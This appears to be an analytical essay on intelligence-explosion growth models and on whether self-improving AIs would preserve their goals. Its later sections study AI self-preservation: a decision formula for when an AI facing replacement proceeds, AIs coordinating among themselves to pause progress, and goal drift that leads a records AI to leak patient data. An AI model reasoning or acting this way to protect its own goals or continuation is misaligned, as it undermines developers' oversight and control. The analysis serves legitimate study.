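The size of the effect is very uncertain. The 2026 essay estimates that investing $100 million in emulation would speed up AI by about one day in expectation. That estimate comes from one of the mostly machine-written appendices. It is an average outcome for a small sum, so it is of little use for judging a project that came close to succeeding, which is the case the post is about.

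The commenter also doubted that anyone could emulate a brain without understanding it, and compared the attempt to simulating a computer chip one transistor at a time. According to the commenter, even the fastest modern computer can't run the 1972 video game Pong at full speed that way. If emulation does require understanding the brain, the post's argument is stronger, because a laboratory that understood the brain well enough to emulate it at a reasonable cost could probably use that understanding to build an AI directly, and would have little reason to finish the emulation first.

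## How fast each route could go

Most recent models of an intelligence explosion start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in general. The equation works the same way whether people, emulations or AIs do the research, so it can be used to compare the routes.

### The growth equation

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, or how much AI work a given amount of computing power can do. In Ord's version of Jones's equation, A improves at the rate

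δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant that reflects how productive each researcher is. λ is the stepping-on-toes exponent. β represents the fishing-out effect, so the higher β is, the faster ideas become harder to find as A rises.

If β is above 0 and the team's size, L, stays fixed, A grows by a smaller percentage each year, so its growth is slower than exponential. Jones argues that technology has grown exponentially because better technology also allowed the population to grow, which supplied more researchers.

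AI software can supply its own researchers. If AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of computing power C, then L = C × A, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Putting this into the equation gives a rate of

δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

Efficiency, A, therefore grows at a rate proportional to A^r, where r = 1 + λ − β. Each improvement adds researchers, which speeds up progress by an amount that depends on λ, but it also makes the next improvement harder to find, by an amount that depends on β. If λ is larger than β, r is above 1 and A reaches infinity at a finite date. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, the percentage growth rate keeps falling.

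Suppose λ is 0.6 and efficiency starts out growing at a continuous rate of 50% a year. Then r is 0.8 if β is 0.8, and 1.2 if β is 0.4.

| Years | Efficiency if r = 0.8 | Efficiency if r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 32 |
| 9 | 25 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 32 | Infinite |
| 20 | 243 | – |

Each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before when r is 1.2, and 15% more when r is 0.8. But after a year the two curves differ by only about 5%, much less than the error in any existing measurement of AI progress.

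Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity. He compares the equation to exponential models of population, which describe early growth well but fail when resources run short. A curve that goes to infinity in finite time could likewise fit AI progress over a very large range of capability before it stopped applying.

### Where emulations fit

Ord does not apply the equation to emulations, so the following is a derivation from it. If a laboratory replaced its staff with emulations whose ability, speed and number never changed, L would jump to a higher level and stay there. This would raise the rate of progress, but A would not feed back into L, so the exponent on A would still be 1 − β, as it was for human researchers.

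Efficiency could still rise a lot. If λ is 0.6 and emulations make the research workforce 100 times as large, progress is 100^0.6, or about 16, times as fast. With β at 0.4 and the same starting point as in the table, efficiency would rise about 35-fold in the first year. By the end of that year, though, the percentage growth rate would have fallen to less than a quarter of its new starting level, because the same workforce would face much harder problems.

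The loop closes when progress adds research labour. This happens if the AIs that the emulations design start doing research themselves, or if cheaper computing lets the laboratory run more emulations. Let s be the share of research labour that grows in proportion to A. The exponent on A is then

1 − β + λ × s

With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, growth accelerates only when s, the AIs' share of the labour, is above two-thirds. If the number of emulations stayed fixed, AIs would have to supply more than twice as much labour as the emulations to reach that point. A large emulated workforce would therefore speed up progress at first but delay the point at which the AIs' own contribution made it self-accelerating. The same formula applies to human staff, who also don't multiply when software improves.

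This assumes that AI labour and emulated labour are interchangeable. If emulations were needed only for a few decisions that AIs made badly, a small number of them could have an effect much larger than their share of the labour.

### Improvement in steps

In Jones's equation, progress is continuous, so every gain speeds up research immediately. In practice, a better training method helps with further research only after someone has used it to train a model. Ord argues that this delay, the generation time, changes which kinds of growth are possible.

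Suppose A starts at 1 and each generation adds A² to it. In the continuous version of this rule, A reaches infinity after one unit of time. When A grows one generation at a time, it goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. This is far faster than exponential growth, but every number in the sequence is finite. If each generation takes at least a day, only finitely many generations can happen before any given date, so A is still finite on that date.

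For A to reach infinity, the generations have to get shorter. Ord's theorem gives the exact conditions. If Tₙ is the length of the nth generation, growth is singular if and only if

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite time, and
- A eventually passes every finite level if the generations continue for ever.

Easily meeting one condition doesn't make up for failing the other. If the generations last 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total length has no limit, so growth is not singular however much capability each generation adds. If they last 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, they all fit into two years, and growth is singular even if each generation adds only one unit of capability.

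Growth can be faster than any exponential without reaching a singularity. Ord thinks this is the more likely outcome once models account for the time each generation takes, because he finds it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero.

### Solomonoff's series

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described the simplest singular case in 1985. Computing speeds had been doubling at regular intervals. If AIs took over the research behind this trend, each doubling would also double the speed of the researchers, who would need half as long for the next one. With two years for the first doubling, the total time is

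2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that the speeds don't have to double. The series still has a finite total if machines of the nth generation are n² times as fast as the first, but not if they are only n times as fast.

After ten of Solomonoff's doublings, computers would be about a thousand times as fast and 34 hours of the four years would remain. The eleventh doubling would have to take 17 hours, including time to build any factory required for the new chips. The series also leaves out the fishing-out effect, even though each doubling of chip performance has historically taken more researchers than the last.

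A minimum generation time removes the singularity but may hardly delay the gains that matter. If no doubling could take less than a month, the thousandfold speed-up would arrive after 4.3 years instead of just under four. It would take seven years with a six-month minimum, and twenty if the doublings did not shorten at all. Ord makes a similar point about safety, arguing that if AI made progress ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade's worth of change, even without a singularity or a change in the shape of the curve.

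### Generation times and ceilings

The routes differ greatly in how long a generation takes and in where the gains run out.

| What improves | Length of a generation | What limits the gains |
|---|---|---|
| An agent's scaffold | Seconds to write, often hours to test | The fixed weights |
| A new model, built by AIs | Months | Training methods, data and chips |
| A new model, built by emulations | Months | The same, and the number of emulations until a loop closes |
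| The method of making chips | Decades | Physics and the cost of factories |

The figures of seconds, months and decades are Ord's. His example of a new chip-making method is a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest details on today's chips. His figure of seconds for scaffolds covers only the time needed to write an edit. The Darwin Gödel Machine took roughly four hours per round because it also had to test its changes. A self-editing AI can't make reliable improvements faster than it can test them.

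The training run is probably the longest unavoidable step in building a new model. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) says that a run can take three months or more. A laboratory could instead keep improving the same model by post-training, or use more efficient methods to reach a given ability with less training. Chan and colleagues consider it unclear how far either approach can go.

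The fastest loops tend to allow the least total improvement. Ord expects scaffold editing to soon stop producing gains if the model stays the same, since the scaffold is only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. A new model has more room to improve, but it could still reach the limits of neural networks, silicon chips or the available training data. Ord warns that an explosion might stop well before the limits of intelligence itself. Two explosions with different starting points might also end at different levels.

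### The routes in numbers

A slow loop can overtake a fast one, as in this invented example. Suppose an AI edits its scaffold every day, and the edits improve its research ability by 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, with each gain half the last. After a week it is 1.21 times as able as at the start, and it barely improves after that. Another laboratory trains a successor every six months, and each successor is twice as able as the one before. The self-editing AI is ahead for the first six months. After two years, the other laboratory has trained four successors, and its latest model is 16 times as able as its first.

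Now suppose that three of the six months are research and three are a training run. If AIs make the research ten times faster, the cycle becomes

3 ÷ 10 + 3 = 3.3 months

This allows seven successors in two years, for a gain of 128 times. If research took no time, it would still allow only eight, for a gain of 256 times. Very fast emulations face the same limit.

To go much faster, the AIs would have to shorten the training run too. If each generation took 10% less time than the last, starting from six months, all the generations together would take five years, and Ord's conditions for a singularity would hold. But the 44th generation would take about two days, including its training run. If each generation were only 1% shorter, the series would take fifty years. AlphaEvolve cut the training time of one version of Gemini by 1%, so only a series close to the fifty-year one has any precedent,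 and that precedent is weak.

A laboratory with a more efficient training method can either finish the same model sooner or train a better one in the same time. Finishing sooner allows more rounds of improvement, but a company competing to have the most capable model might prefer to keep its training run at three months.

### How the routes combine

A laboratory can both edit scaffolds and train successors. In the invented example, each new model could edit its own scaffold during its first week, for a 1.21-fold gain. If these gains carried over to later models and multiplied, the model that arrived after two years would be 16 × 1.21⁴, or about 34, times as able as the first. If each new model instead had to start again with a plain scaffold, that model would be about 19 times as able after its week of editing. In either case the successors provide most of the gain, because each one makes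 further gains from self-editing possible.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives a more general way to combine loops, in which the strength of each loop is the product of the strengths of its links. For example, if a 1% rise in efficiency makes AIs 2% more capable, and each 1% of capability speeds up research by 0.3%, the loop's strength is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. After some adjustment for ideas getting harder to find, the strengths of separate loops add up, and growth accelerates without outside help if the total exceeds 1. Better AI also brings in revenue, which buys more chips for training, experiments and AI researchers. A software loop of 0.6 would die out on its own, but adding revenue loops with a combined strength of 0.5 would bring the total to 1.1.

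The total doesn't show how quickly progress would accelerate. Researchers can use better software almost as soon as it is ready, while Chan and colleagues point out that manufacturing and construction usually delay better hardware by years. If the total passes 1 only because of the hardware loops, progress might accelerate over decades.

Recent growth in effective computing power also owes a lot to spending on chips. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware multiplies it by about 1.5 a year, investment by 2.5 and more efficient algorithms by 3. A software explosion on a fixed stock of chips would start with only the factor of 3. AI would have to speed up algorithmic progress to more than twice its present rate just to match the current overall growth.

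Ord sketches how progress might unfold if generations have a minimum length. At first, people drive exponential progress. As AIs take over the work, generations get shorter and growth becomes super-exponential. Once generations reach their minimum length, progress becomes exponential again, but much faster than before. Finally, it slows as capability nears a ceiling.

### Forethought's software-only models

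The standard models of an intelligence explosion in software alone come from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked whether such an explosion would happen, and Davidson and Tom Houlden asked how fast and how large it would be. Both models use a version of Jones's equation and assume that AI has fully automated AI research.

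The main quantity in this work is the return to research, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. In Jones's equation it is λ ÷ β, and writers often call it r. It differs from Ord's exponent, but the two always fall on the same side of 1. In the worked cases above, an exponent of 0.8 corresponds to a return of 0.75, and an exponent of 1.2 to a return of 1.5.

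Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson, Eth and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, report Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates of the return in three fields of AI research. The central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9. If AI did all the research, the return stayed this high and nothing else slowed the work, progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half.

The increase in labour helps explain such a fast result. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AIs reached expert level at about today's running costs, one leading developer could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. It now employs thousands. With λ at 0.6, a thousand times as many researchers would make progress about 63 times as fast. Emulations on the same chips would supply a tiny fraction of this labour, because each needs so many chips.

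But research also needs computing power for experiments, and a developer with a fixed number of chips has to divide them between running AI researchers and testing their ideas. Chan and colleagues say the limited evidence rules out a software-only explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. One may still be possible if researchers can learn enough from small experiments, but nobody has the data to settle the question.

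### Many weak researchers and one strong one

The Forethought models treat research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that no number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than the person who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

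Tadepalli's own model divides AI research into many tasks. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it gets done on them per unit of computing power. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. Better efficiency alone lets AIs do their share of the tasks with less computing power, but people still have to do the rest. If capability improves without efficiency, the same computing power is spread over more and more tasks.

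This objection affects the routes differently. Copying emulations or making them cheaper improves only efficiency, though a good emulation would start with nearly all the capability of a human researcher. A new AI model can improve both efficiency and capability.

Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. Both are above the threshold of 1, but the 95% intervals are very wide, at 0.60 to 8.22 and 0.45 to 2.52. Of the simulations that allowed for this uncertainty, 49% led to an explosion. The speed of efficiency progress mattered most. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Existing estimates of this speed differ by a factor of ten.

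The 49% is best read as a sign of how little is known, since small changes in the inputs would change it a lot. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments, so the true chance could be lower even if every estimate in it is right.

### Whether present feedback sustains itself

The software-only models mostly ask what would happen after AI had taken over the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates how strong the feedback is now. Its condition for self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three quantities, and the product has to exceed 1:

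1. The return to research. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the estimate is 1.
2. The extra research effort that results from a small improvement in AI capability.
3. The improvement in capability that results from more efficient algorithms. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 adds roughly 6.5 points.

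The remaining unknown is how much one more point on the index raises research effort. To pass the threshold, each point would have to raise it by 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If AI made researchers four times as productive over that period, as Anthropic's staff reported, each point raised their productivity by about 9%. For each point to raise it by 15%, the 16 points would have had to make researchers about ten times as productive.

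A fourfold gain is almost certainly too high. If the true gain was twofold, each point was worth only about 4%. Either way, the calculation suggests that feedback was not self-sustaining on average over this period. That may not hold for the newest models, because the benefit per point is probably rising. An improvement that saves researchers almost no time in a model that can barely write code can save them days in a good coding agent.

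The estimated return of 1 may also be out of date. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than before and algorithmic progress has not sped up to match, the return is below 1.

Feedback too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress a great deal. With 9% per point, the product is about 0.6. If human researchers and outside computing power keep growing steadily, the same model implies that progress eventually settles at

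1 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 2.5

times the rate those inputs would produce alone. This too is a derivation, and it depends on the doubtful 9%. But it means that a laboratory could see its research speed up more than twofold without an explosion being under way.

Chan and colleagues also think AI has not yet reached the threshold, but that newer systems are probably getting close. The two assessments could both be right even if returns would be above 1 after full automation, because people still do much of the research and more efficient software doesn't produce more people.

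### Burtsev's reproduction number

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, puts the same threshold in terms borrowed from epidemics. An infection spreads if each case causes more than one new case. Burtsev's reproduction number for AI research is

χ × a ÷ σ

Whether improvements build on each other depends on the ratio aχ/σ, where a is the amount by which better AI could raise research productivity, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, review, training and deployment, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. A small improvement leads to larger ones in later cycles if the ratio is above 1, and its effects fade if the ratio is below 1. For example, if a is 3 and σ is 2, the ratio is 0.75 when half the gains survive and 1.35 when 90% do. A laboratory could therefore cross the threshold by removing a bottleneck in review, without changing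 its best model.

Spending more on research speeds up progress but, in Burtsev's basic model, doesn't change the reproduction number. Rapid progress is therefore poor evidence that AI is improving itself. The time an improvement takes to return as better research also limits how fast improvements can build on one another. If that time is six months and the reproduction number is 2, the effect of a small improvement can at most double every six months, however much the laboratory spends.

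Burtsev defines human-level AI as halfway to the limit of the current approach and superintelligence as 80% of the way there. Only the strength of the feedback, *a*, varies between the simulations.

| Strength of feedback (a) | Years to human-level AI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

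Burtsev chose most of these settings to illustrate different kinds of growth, so the dates are not forecasts. Feedback shortens the later stage much more than the earlier one, so two forecasters who nearly agree about when human-level AI will arrive could disagree by decades about what happens next. When a is 0.5, the reproduction number never reaches 1, but superintelligence still arrives about 22 years sooner than it would without feedback. In the three cases with stronger feedback, the number is above 1 for a time, then falls below it as the remaining ideas become too hard to find, unless a new approach moves the limit.

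Laboratories can also cross the threshold together. Suppose two laboratories copy each other's improvements, and each improvement leads to an average of 0.7 further improvements at the laboratory that made it and 0.4 at the other. Neither laboratory would be self-amplifying alone, but the pair has a reproduction number of 1.1. This supports Hanson's view that improvement may be spread across many competitors, but not the idea that spreading it out makes it slow.

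### Parts that stop improving

All these estimates use past averages, but AI is likely to help with some parts of research much more than others. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each account for half the cost, and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper. The total cost falls from 1 to 0.505, so efficiency nearly doubles, but it can't rise much further until AI also improves the other process. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls such episodes growth spurts. The measured feedback can be above 1 during a growth spurt.

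Some parts are also close to their natural limits. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, perfecting it can at most double its speed.

Many algorithmic improvements help most in very large training runs. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimate that pretraining algorithms have improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If future ideas also need ever larger runs to be useful, software progress on a fixed stock of chips will slow even if AIs keep producing good ideas. Past rates of progress would then be a misleading guide to a software-only explosion, because developers achieved them while their computing power was growing several-fold a year.

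### How capability is measured

The shape of a growth curve depends partly on the scale. Chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. But Elo ratings rise with the logarithm of the odds of beating a fixed opponent, so measured by those odds, the same programs have improved exponentially. A claim that AI capability is growing super-exponentially can similarly be true on one reasonable scale and false on another.

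Ord shows that singular growth is less sensitive to the choice of scale, because if a quantity goes to infinity at some date, so does its logarithm. But some scales go to infinity when nothing remarkable has happened. An AI that gets 99% of its tasks right makes a mistake every 100 tasks on average, and one that gets 99.9% right makes one every 1,000. If it reaches 100%, the average number of tasks between mistakes becomes infinite, although the AI could already do those tasks nearly every time.

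METR's time horizon, the length of task an AI completes half the time, has a similar weakness. The horizon could become infinite for an AI that handled every kind of task in the test but lacked creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples. Tadepalli estimates the return to capability from the time horizon, so the 3.45 may partly reflect progress on well-defined software tasks. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were good at such tasks but could not tell when a research project was failing.

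Jones's equation avoids having to measure intelligence by letting A stand for efficiency, but it therefore describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour. Ord regards this as a kind of lower bound, since AIs could also work on making themselves more intelligent. That is reasonable if the AIs are already as good as human researchers. If they lack some ability that research needs, a model that counts only labour could be too optimistic, because it would predict an explosion even though all the copies, however many there were, would get stuck at the same point.

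Even perfect measurements over a few years could not show whether growth would produce a singularity. Both of Ord's conditions concern what happens over an unlimited series of generations, and a process that looks explosive now can slow down later, or the reverse. Monthly growth that went from 10% to 20% to 30% would be super-exponential, but it would never produce a singularity if the pattern continued. Ord suggests that laboratories report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. Generation times are far easier to measure than intelligence, and if they stopped getting shorter, that would be evidence that one important source of acceleration was running out.

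## Whether goals carry over, and whether an AI would proceed

The growth models above assume that AIs work on improving AI as soon as they can. An AI with goals of its own might hold back, because the improved system might not share them. Even mild caution would slow progress a lot. In the earlier invented example, a 3.3-month cycle allowed seven successors in two years, each twice as able as the last. If the AIs spent another three months checking each successor's goals, they could build only three in that time, and the gain would fall from 128-fold to eightfold.

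### Omohundro's case for caution

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture from the year before, gives an AI reasons both to improve itself and to be careful about it:

1. An AI with a goal takes the actions that it expects to achieve the goal best.
2. Better algorithms would help with almost any goal, and would go on helping for as long as the AI ran. It therefore has a strong reason to improve itself.
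3. An edit that subtly changed the goal would last just as long. By the standard of its present goal, the AI would then behave badly for the rest of its existence.
4. It therefore has reason to study itself closely, and to work out exactly what its goals are, before it changes anything.

For example, an agent that loves books would not want an edit that made it burn them.

Omohundro described three cases in which an AI might change its own goals. An AI's goal might refer to the stored record of that goal, so that rewriting the record would satisfy it. An AI might save space by deleting parts of a bulky goal that it never expected to need. It might also adopt a desire for revenge, even when revenge would harm it, and let others see this desire as a deterrent. He thought all three cases were unusual, and he expected AIs to go ahead with improving themselves, but carefully.

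### Salib's argument

The law professor Peter Salib goes further. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an improved AI threatens the original in the same way that a very capable AI threatens people. He talks of AIs' fears and wishes, but only as shorthand for how a goal-seeking system would act. His argument has roughly these premises:

1. High ability is compatible with almost any goal, so an improved AI need not share the goals of the AI that made it.
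2. If it didn't, it would compete with the original for resources, and would probably win.
3. The original can't make sure that the goals match, because that is the alignment problem, which people haven't solved either.
4. An AI clever enough to improve AI would understand all this.

Such an AI would therefore wait until it had solved alignment.

The third premise is surprising, since a program can easily copy the objective it was trained on. Salib explains it by goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns to value something that was only correlated with reward during training. He cites an AI that was rewarded for opening chests in a virtual world with more chests than keys. When researchers moved it to a world with more keys than chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for.

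An AI rewarded for making paper clips might come to value bending metal. If it trained a successor on the same objective, the successor might find casting quicker and come to value that instead. The successor would make more paper clips, but the original would regard it as a failure. To prevent this, the original would have to pass on the values it had actually learned, and nobody knows how to find those among billions of weights.

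Salib finds problems even with exact copies. If an AI wants to maximise the metal that it bends itself, each copy will want to do the bending, and the copies become rivals. Large groups can also behave in ways that none of their members intended, as companies and governments do. He concedes that running the same AI on faster hardware is fairly low-risk. This matters because faster chips and more copies provide much of the extra labour in models of an intelligence explosion, and neither requires changing any weights.

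### When the pause would come

According to Salib, whether an AI holds back depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: recognising the risk, improving AI, and aligning the improved AI with itself. He thinks this order is by far the most likely, because an AI needs some awareness of its goals before it can deliberately improve itself, and because there are many more ways to build a capable AI than to build one with particular goals. He predicts that progress will level off for a time when AIs reach roughly human ability, at least if the AIs can influence it.

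If alignment turned out to be easier than improvement, an AI could improve itself without pausing. Salib thinks this would be good news, since people can already improve AI and would probably solve alignment soon.

The first step of Salib's ordering is doubtful, because the Darwin Gödel Machine improved its own code without needing to consider whether its goals were at stake. Salib sets such systems aside, since his argument is about AIs that act rationally on their goals. He separately warns of a serious danger that people might use narrow AIs that are unaware of their own situation to improve AI. Drexler's collection of AI services would work in much this way, so Salib's argument leaves out one plausible route to an intelligence explosion.

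An AI might also recognise the risk and proceed anyway. Salib notes that GPT-4 could already explain why an AI might fear an improved AI. Most people can likewise understand why humans might fear more capable AI systems, but AI companies are still building them.

### Why an AI might go ahead

An AI might not care whether its successor shares its goals. A language model may have no goal beyond its current task, in which case it loses nothing if its successor has different goals. Another AI might want a disease cured and be content for any system to cure it.

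An AI might also go ahead because people ordered or trained it to. If a model declined to work on a successor, the laboratory could train it further or use a different one, so the work would end up being done by models that were willing. Reluctance would matter more if AIs chose their own research tasks, but people still assign most of them.

*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with almost any aim. This is Omohundro's second step, and it alone doesn't answer Salib, who accepts the benefit but thinks the risk outweighs it.

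A simple calculation shows when the risk would be worth taking. Suppose p is the chance that the improved AI shares the original's goals, g is how many times better it would achieve them, and q is the chance that the original can still pursue them if it holds back. If an improved AI with other goals is worth nothing to the original, but does no harm, the original should go ahead when

p × g > q

If p is 0.5 and g is 1.5, the left side is 0.75. An AI that nobody threatens should then hold back, because its q is 1, but an AI that a rival will probably overtake should go ahead, because its q might be only 0.2. Present AIs are closer to the second case, because developers replace their models every few months. Salib mentions that people tend to stop running obsolete models, but he treats this as a reason for AIs to want slower progress. An AI that could not slow progress would have a reason to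 help design its replacement.

Salib responds to the threat from rivals by suggesting that AIs may be better than people at agreeing to stop. They could show one another their code, or reason that exact copies will make the same choice, and there might be very few of them at first. He also suggests that the race may be a stag hunt, where each side is happy to hold back if the others do, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by going ahead whatever the others do. But an agreement among AIs would not bind the people building more AIs, so a pause would need those people's cooperation too. The LessWrong post *what do people mean by recursive self improvement* suggests that weaker AIs might help people slow the race for this reason, provided the AIs care enough about surviving.

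Finally, an AI might solve the problem for itself. It could start with changes that seem safe, such as faster chips and better tools, and use what it gained to check riskier ones. It could also keep a backup. Salib, commenting as petersalib on the AI Alignment Forum, objected that an AI whose goals had changed would want to keep the new ones, so it would not want to restore the backup. The AI could avoid this by leaving the old version in charge until tests of the new one were finished, as long as the tests could detect a change in goals.

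If AIs can solve the problem, Salib's plateau lasts only until they do. AIs working at ten times human speed would do twenty years of human work in two, unless slow experiments delayed them. The solution would also protect only the AI's own goals, whether or not people shared them.

### An edit that leaves the wording of a goal alone

The same LessWrong post's claim that "hard" self-improvement carries no danger of misalignment fails if an edit can change what a goal refers to.

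Suppose an AI runs a hospital's records with the goal "never reveal a patient's details". It first represents each patient separately, but to save memory it rewrites this part of itself to keep only a statistical summary of each group of similar patients. The goal's wording stays the same, but "a patient's details" now means the summary, because the AI no longer represents individual patients. It might release a document that identifies one person, because the release barely affects the summary. The AI now protects something different, although it has neither created a successor nor edited its goal.

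Omohundro's exception about storage has the same weakness. An AI that deletes the parts of its goal it expects never to need is relying on its forecast. If a situation covered by those parts does arise, the AI will act on a different goal from the one it had before.

Performance can also get worse when the goal stays the same. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes a drift in which a system's true score falls because the proxy used to measure the objective differs from the objective itself. Successive edits can keep raising the proxy score while the system gets worse at what its makers wanted.

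An AI that understood these risks would have reason to test its edits as thoroughly as it would test a successor.

### Löb's theorem in a small example

An AI might refuse to accept any change without proof that the changed system could be trusted. Suppose an agent runs a chemical plant and opens a valve only if it can prove from its axioms that this is safe. It is considering a successor that uses the same axioms and follows the same rule, but finds proofs faster. Before switching the successor on, the agent wants to prove that whenever the successor proves an action safe, the action really is safe. For one valve, it needs to prove this:

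If the axioms prove that opening the valve is safe, then opening the valve is safe.

This looks trivial for an agent that already relies on the axioms. But by Löb's theorem, any system of this kind that can prove "if I can prove P, then P" can also prove P. With □P for "the axioms prove P", and ⊢ for "the axioms prove that", the theorem is

if ⊢ (□P → P), then ⊢ P

The agent could therefore prove that opening the valve was safe without knowing anything about the valve. If it could trust its axioms in this way about every statement, it could prove every statement, including 0 = 1, and the axioms would be inconsistent. A consistent agent can trust the successor's proof of a statement only if it can already prove the statement itself. That is little help, since the successor was meant to find proofs the agent had not found.

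The agent would also need to prove the same statement to install the faster proof search in its own code. A Gödel machine, which edits itself only after proving that the edit is worthwhile, would face this difficulty whenever an edit's value depended on trusting the machine's later proofs.

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) called this the Löbian obstacle. They modelled "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The obstacle rules out the most obvious kind of trust in a successor, but not all trust. One way round it is to give each successor weaker axioms, which its maker's stronger axioms can prove sound, but then each generation can prove less than the one before. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* reports that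 Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found two ways to build an endless sequence of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a chosen level of deductive power.

The agent can't avoid the problem by checking each of the successor's decisions in advance. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares (2015) consider future versions of an agent that are far more intelligent than the current one. If the agent could predict everything such a version would do, it would have little need to build one.

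### Later answers

Several later approaches change the agent's logic or require less than a general proof. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that many standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents reason about themselves, and offers two that don't.

Another approach uses probability instead of proof. Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses this to sketch conditions under which an agent would not want to modify itself. The agents in the paper follow updateless decision theory, which means they take the action they would have wanted to commit to before they knew what situation they would be in.

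Their simplest result covers an agent that chooses its whole plan at once. For any plan that includes self-modification, another plan produces the same outward behaviour without it. A robot could pretend to rewire itself with a soldering iron, then act as the rewired robot would have done. If outcomes depend only on behaviour, self-modification can't be strictly better. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because the agent settles everything in one calculation and no part of it has to trust another. Their second result covers an agent that makes its decisions one at a time, but it assumes that the agent never gets stuck with decisions that are each sensible but poor in combination. They don't think this result explains why the agent should trust itself.

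These results also have little bearing on improvement. A self-modification in this model only sets what the agent will do in certain situations, whereas an AI in an intelligence explosion would change itself to find actions that it can't find now.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces exact proof with approximate trust in a successor over a limited period of simulated behaviour. This is much closer to how developers test models, and it shares the weakness that a fault may appear after the test ends.

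Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, still relies on proof but would require a separate proof for each modification. This can work for precisely defined properties. For example, if a fixed checker confirmed that every new version of a program wrote only to its own folder, the program would not have to prove that all its future reasoning was sound. But nobody can yet state "has the same goals as I do" as a precise property of a neural network, let alone prove it.

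The Löbian obstacle would therefore slow progress only if AIs required general proof. Present systems accept changes on the basis of tests, which leaves some risk at every step. People likewise hand work to cleverer colleagues without proving that they are reliable.

### How the risk differs between routes

The risk builds up over repeated changes. If each change has an independent 1% chance of altering an AI's goals unnoticed, the chance that the goals stay intact is 93% after seven successors but only 45% after 80 edits, roughly the number in one run of the Darwin Gödel Machine. If the risk were 10% for each successor, the chance after seven would be 48%. A fast loop, which makes many changes, therefore needs each change to be much safer than a slow loop does.

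| Change | How the goals could change | How strong the reason to hold back is |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold edit | The AI rewrites its instructions or memory files | Weak for one edit, since the text is readable and easy to restore |
| Fine-tuned copy | Training shifts what the copy values | Moderate, since the original can test the copy first |
| New model | It learns its goals afresh | Strong, if the AI cares about its goals |
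| More copies of one AI | Goals about "me" now refer to different systems | Weak, unless the copies compete |
| Unedited emulation | Experience changes its outlook | Weak at first |
| Edited emulation | An edit has side effects on feeling or judgement | Strong for large edits |

These ratings are judgements and assume that the AI has lasting goals. If the ratings are right, caution would most delay new models, which have the most room for improvement.

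### Values in emulations

A new copy of an emulated person starts with that person's values, but even perfect copying can cause conflict when goals refer to oneself, a problem Salib describes. If the original wanted to run the laboratory, every copy also wants to run it, and only one can.

The copies' values would also change with experience. An emulation running at ten times human speed would live through fifty years in five calendar years. People's values often change over such a long time, and an emulation's surroundings would be much stranger than a person's. Salib argues that a very fast emulation would almost inevitably become very different from the person it came from, because it would face different opportunities and trade-offs and would find the slow outside world hard to deal with. Its colleagues would probably be other fast emulations, so the group's values could drift together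 without any of them noticing. Restoring saved copies would limit the drift, but the experience gained since they were saved would be lost.

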